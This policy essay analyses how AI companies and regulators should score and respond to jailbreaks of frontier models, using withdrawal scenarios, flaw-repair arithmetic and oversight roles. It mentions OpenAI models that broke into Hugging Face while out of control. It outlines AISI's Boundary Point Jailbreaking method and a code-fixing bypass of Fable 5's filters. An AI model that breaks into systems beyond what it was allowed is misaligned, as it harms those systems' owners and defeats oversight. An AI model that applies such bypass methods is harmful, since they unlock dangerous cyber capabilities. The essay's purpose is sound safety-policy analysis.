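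Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the company rates a publicly shared prompt that disables the safeguards for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0. In another of the company's examples, a bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used Java software, would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same bypass would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

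### How the June report would score

| Axis | Evidence about Amazon's technique | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws | Above zero |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand | Low to middling |
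| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but anyone might have thought of it | Zero or full marks |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the report scores CJS-0, and the other three axes would matter only if a reviewer disagreed about the first axis.

Such a reviewer would have trouble scoring discoverability. The draft gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the top score to one so easy to find that it is effectively public. Amazon's technique arguably fit both descriptions. It became public on 12 June anyway, when Anthropic said in a statement quoted by SecureWorld that the technique involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

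An official could also reject the zero for capability gain, because Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws and Anthropic's comparison covers only what they found. The same request might have worked on a flaw that no other model could find, which Anthropic specifically wants Fable 5's filters to prevent. Before entering a zero, testers should try the technique on a few flaws that only a Mythos-class model has found. That might take a day or two, and it would address the government's apparent worry about the next bypass.

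CNAS proposes a different set of four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's: universality, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how far the technique has spread. The fourth, depth, is a useful addition. It covers whether a bypass works for one answer, a whole conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. Amazon's technique would probably score low on depth, because people did part of the work between the model's answers.

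Testers also need a way to grade what the model produced. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use risk, grades each output on four levels by what it enables, regardless of how hard it was to make. A crash that would take major new research to turn into an attack ranks well below a working attack. Code ranks between the two if it already gives an intruder something dangerous, such as access to services inside a network, but still needs more engineering. Most of the June output only identified flaws, so it would rank low, though the exploit demonstration might rank higher.

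Even a good severity score isn't enough to decide how to respond to a bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's scale with CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 score for software flaws. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected machine, and the US cyber-defence agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. A scale for bypasses could fail in the same way, because a bypass is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The article's author discloses having helped to found a competing scale, but the history of CVSS supports the warning.

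### Counting repairs and comparing substitutes

Officials can't look up which repairs a withdrawal would interrupt. The US database of known flaws is behind even on published ones. According to *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs* (Cimpanu, 2026), NIST, which runs the database, stopped adding details to most entries in April 2026.

They could ask, though, because the AI company knows its largest security customers. Each customer could report within a day how many serious flaws it was repairing with the model, how many of those flaws attackers were already exploiting, and how long it would need to switch. Some companies may soon have similar figures. More than 200 signed a letter in August that endorses measuring coverage, the speed of containment and whether fixes work, according to CyberScoop's *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026). The letter sets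 no binding targets.

Customers who want to keep a tool have a reason to exaggerate, and a quick survey would miss most small maintainers. Attackers would also want to steal a central record of unrepaired flaws, so officials should ask only for numbers. Even rough numbers would have been useful in June, especially from the Glasswing members that had been working with Mythos Preview for two months.

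In June Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the attack. A decision to withdraw a model also has to take into account whether defenders have an approved substitute that could make the same repair.

CNAS wants the government to try each bypass on models from across the industry. Companies already have a channel for sharing bypasses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another. Sharing a bypass that still works gives more people a chance to leak it, which is a reason to send it only to a few testers at each company.

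If the same technique works on several companies' models, withdrawing one of them mostly sends attackers to the others. Officials would then have to restrict all of them or look for another measure. They also need to compare the models again each time they consider a restriction. A comparison made in June would have been badly out of date by late October, when OpenAI was offering GPT-6.1 Terra to ordinary subscribers even though it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk (Pogorelec, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*).

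### The narrowest measure that works

CNAS lists four measures a government can ask for, from mildest to harshest: patching the bypass, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and ending public access. It also suggests protecting the likely targets. If a bypass helps people break into water utilities, for example, the government can help the utilities tighten their security while the model stays online.

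New tools may make that easier. OpenAI and Cisco released one in November that lets AI agents block attempts to exploit a flaw, which temporarily protects an organisation while it tests the patch, according to Geller (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation*. The tool could protect a team when a model's withdrawal delays its repair, provided the agents don't run on the withdrawn model.

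In June the mildest measure, a filter against Amazon's technique, took about two weeks to build. In the meantime, Anthropic could perhaps have routed all code-fixing requests to Opus 4.8. Programmers would have lost Fable 5 for much of their work, but everyone else could have kept it.

There was even less reason to withdraw Mythos 5, because a way around Fable 5's filters is useless to a vetted partner who already has the same model with fewer filters. If officials distrusted a partner, they could have asked Anthropic to end that partner's access.

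The argument against always choosing the mildest measure is that a patch stops one technique and attackers move to the next. An official who has watched three patches fail in a week has good reason to use a stronger measure. A measure can also be severe even if everybody keeps an account. The July filter disconnected nobody but may still have hurt defenders more than the shutdown did. The best measure disrupts the least repair work for the protection it gives, and officials can't identify it without the count from the second step.

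### Notice and exemptions in numbers

The table shows how many flaws attackers find before defenders repair them, under notice and under exemptions. It uses the earlier example of 1,000 known flaws, in which defenders repair each flaw at a rate of 0.02 a day and attackers find it at a rate of 0.002 a day. After a withdrawal, defenders who lose the model work at half speed.

| Measure | Attackers keep 80% | Attackers keep 30% |
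|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 91 | 91 |
| Immediate permanent withdrawal | 138 | 57 |
| Permanent withdrawal after 30 days' notice | 115 | 73 |
| Permanent withdrawal with all defenders exempt | 74 | 29 |
| The same, but the exemption starts after 14 days | 84 | 33 |
| Immediate withdrawal for seven days only | 95 | 88 |

During 30 days' notice, both sides work at full speed. Attackers reach 44 flaws, defenders repair 439, and 517 are left. If attackers keep 80% of their speed once the restriction begins, they reach 13.8% of the remaining flaws, or 71, for a total of 115. If they keep 30%, they reach 29 more, for a total of 73. Attackers therefore reach 23 fewer flaws than with no notice in the first case, but 16 more in the second.

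Withdrawing a model with notice always produces a result between those of withdrawing it at once and leaving it online. Notice therefore reduces harm only when withdrawal is harmful, and in that case leaving the model online would be better still. A government that wants to give defenders a month to prepare should first consider whether to withdraw the model at all.

Some models are withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the race between attackers and defenders. A company may find a model too expensive to run, or a government may distrust the supplier, as with Kaspersky. Advance notice is clearly worth giving in these cases, and the roughly 100 days allowed in the Kaspersky case is a reasonable precedent.

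An exemption for defenders beats both alternatives in either column, but it is the least realistic row because it assumes that every defender qualifies. If the exempt teams look after only half the flaws, the total in the first column is 106, the average of 74 and 138, which is better than notice but worse than leaving the model alone. Lutnick's list of approved organisations came 14 days after the order, and a delay of that length adds ten flaws to the first column. A government could use the access tiers that Anthropic set up in October to have such a list ready before it needs one.

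The main objection to exemptions is that they are unfair. A regional hospital that never applied for one loses the model, while a large security firm keeps it and wins customers. A partial answer is to keep a basic tier open to emergency applications during the withdrawal. Anyone repairing a flaw that attackers are already using could apply and get a decision within hours.

### Deadlines and conditions for return

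When a model goes offline, defenders who relied on it may miss disclosure deadlines. Whoever set the deadline could extend it by the working time each team lost. A team that works at half speed for 18 days would get nine more days, and a team that never used the model would get none. Most reports come from companies such as Anthropic and Google, which could announce the rule in advance and let maintainers claim the extra days with a short form.

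The objection to extra time is that attackers don't pause, and users who don't know about a flaw can't protect themselves by switching off the affected program. If somebody is already exploiting the flaw, the risk to users outweighs the maintainers' convenience, and the deadline should stand. The case for extra time is strongest when a patch is nearly finished and there is no sign of an attack.

An order withdrawing a model should state the conditions for its return. In June, those conditions emerged from talks instead. Besides training the new filter, Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for the government's tests. The company describes these promises as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals. People outside the talks can't tell which ones were required to get the models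 back, and some have little to do with Amazon's technique.

An order can't sensibly require a model that nobody can jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A workable condition would specify which technique the filter must stop, how often it must succeed and who tests it. It should also limit how many harmless requests the filter may block. Otherwise, the company could get back online fastest by blocking nearly everything, including requests for repairs.

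Every order also needs an end date. A restriction loses its purpose once an open-weight model can do what the restricted model does, which in mid-2026 took a matter of months. A fixed date might encourage a company to wait instead of fixing the problem, in which case an official could renew the order but would have to explain why.

### Five hard cases

In May 2025, Anthropic listed several ways someone might get around its safeguards for long enough to do harm, including universal jailbreaks, abuse of exemptions for trusted users, and theft of the model's files. It thought all of them unlikely, but they are still good tests for a plan like this one.

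Testers find universal jailbreaks fairly often, which weakens the case for shutting a model down because of one. In February 2026 AISI developed a method for finding them called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. CNAS explains that the tester begins with a batch of harmful requests that the model refuses. Adding random noise to the text gets some of them through, and the tester uses the proportion that gets through to judge whether a change to the attack has helped. The tester then gradually removes the noise while improving the attack, until it works on requests that read normally. In April AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report another for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, and research by one of them found dozens or more in two of four leading models.

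If every universal jailbreak led to a shutdown, few strong models would stay online for long. The response should depend on who has the technique and what new attacks it enables. If only a testing institute has it, the company can repair the filter quietly. If it is on a public forum and enables attacks that aren't possible with any open model, the company should suspend public access immediately but keep access open for vetted users.

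If the model's files are stolen, the company should do the opposite and quickly give more defenders access. An order can't affect the thief's private copy, so switching off the hosted model slows only the defenders. In the example, if attackers keep all their speed and defenders keep half, attackers reach 167 flaws instead of 91. The company would have a reason to go offline only if the intruders might still be inside its systems, where they could tamper with the model that customers use.

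Attackers may also rush to use a model before a notice period ends. In the 80% case, a notice period of any length is still better than immediate withdrawal if attackers work less than 1.6 times as fast as usual during it. If defenders also work a quarter faster, this limit rises to twice the attackers' usual speed. The real margin is smaller, because attackers can save what the model produces and use it later. The company can reduce the rush by refusing new accounts from the first day of notice, much as the Kaspersky ban stopped new sales before it stopped updates.

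Exempting vetted users can be better than withdrawing the model from everyone, even if some impostors pass the checks. In the 80% case, if every attacker got through, attackers would reach 91 flaws, the same as with no restriction, compared with 138 if the model were withdrawn from everyone. In the 30% case, the exemption is better than a complete withdrawal until impostors restore attackers to 60% of their original speed. But these averages don't account for differences in how much harm each attacker could do. One impostor with Red Team Access who attacks a power grid could do more damage than a hundred who find ordinary flaws, so the highest tier needs stricter checks and may have to close first.

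An order shouldn't depend on nationality, because ordinary identity systems aren't built to check it in real time, as Noelle Murata of the security firm Xcape told SecureWorld. Officials can instead name approved organisations and let each one take responsibility for its staff. Lutnick's second letter worked this way, and the ACE exemption for security tools similarly depends on what the recipient does and where. Volunteer projects would still need separate treatment, because a library that American hospitals use may have a single maintainer in Brazil and no organisation to approve.

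### When to shut a model down at once

The strongest argument for acting first comes from export law. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes the view that a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative choice, because officials can stop the danger immediately and argue about the technical merits later. A mistaken suspension does limited damage if it is short. In the example, seven days without the model leaves defenders about four flaws worse off if attackers have good substitutes, and two or three better off if they don't. If the suspension stops attackers completely, defenders are six flaws better off. The loss could be somewhat larger, because defenders may be slowest in the first week, while they are still switching tools.

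This supports a brief emergency stop to public access when the danger is serious and the facts are unclear, but not an order without an end date. The same mistake would leave 47 flaws unaddressed if it became permanent.

An immediate shutdown that lasts more than a few days is right only if all of these conditions hold. The bypass must give attackers an ability they can't get from open models or a rival's hosted model. They must already be using the bypass or be able to learn it within days. The company must be unable to stop them in time by filtering or closing accounts. It must also still control the model, so that switching it off ends their access. In the terms of the example, attackers must lose a larger share of their speed than defenders do, by enough to offset the longer time each flaw stays open.

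Suppose someone posts a prompt on a Saturday night that makes Fable 5 write working browser exploits in one attempt. Criminals start using it on Sunday, no open model comes close, and Anthropic expects a new filter to take ten days. Anthropic should withdraw Fable 5 from the public on Sunday without notice. Mythos users could keep their access, because the prompt gives them no new capability.

Vetted users should also lose access if the danger comes from one of their accounts and the company can't tell which, or if the model itself is out of control, like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. In either case, the company can restore each group's access as soon as it has ruled that group out.

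On the public evidence, the June order met only the last condition, that the model was under the company's control. Amazon's technique was easy to copy, but it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, and Anthropic knew of no harmful use. If officials had secret evidence about a China-linked group with access to Mythos, briefly suspending the Mythos partners' access might have been justified.

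### Who should decide

The company can act fastest, because it sees the requests and can close accounts or change a filter without asking anyone. But it loses sales when it withdraws a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers also tend to understate the severity of a bypass, because they like to boast about how well their models resist attack. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers, says they listen but dispute how serious the findings are. Companies' published safety frameworks don't fully solve these problems. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

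A regulator can compare companies and use secret intelligence, but it can also act on a grudge or a rumour. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, called the June order "a standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Dario Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, after an outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. The Cato Institute called for Congress to set the process in a commentary published the day after the order. Even under existing law, the Commerce Department had a more orderly option. It could in principle have put the models on the export control list, as the essay in Harvard Law Review explains. An entry on that list describes a kind of technology, so it could have covered comparable models from other companies.

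Courts are independent but slow. When Anthropic challenged the government-wide ban on its products, a judge blocked it after 27 days, which was quick for a court. The June order lasted 18 days. A court can't be the first check on a short emergency order, though it can stop one from turning into a long one.

These strengths suggest a division of labour, though this is an inference, not a published plan. The company would act in the first hours. A regulator could then order a withdrawal for up to seven days if it gave its reasons in writing. To renew the order, it would need outside experts to confirm the rating, and after 30 days it would need a court's approval. The exact time limits matter less than the principle that the longer an order lasts, the more people outside the government must agree to it.

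The regulator should have to show that its testers reproduced the bypass, how the bypass scored on each axis, how an open-weight model and the main rival models performed on the same task, how many repairs would stop, and why a narrower measure wouldn't work. The regulator may have to keep some of this evidence secret. Experts with security clearances could review it, as 13 members of the encryption panel did in the 1990s. Such experts would be hard to find, since many of the people who understand these models work for the companies that make them.

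Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal for researchers who think a company has rated their bypass too low. An independent expert would review the rating, and a company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics. The same experts could hear appeals from companies that think a regulator has rated a bypass too high. They should also hear from defenders, because an AI company's customers have no say in an order addressed to the company. In June, one customer who objected had to sue the government, and Fable 5 was available again eight days later.
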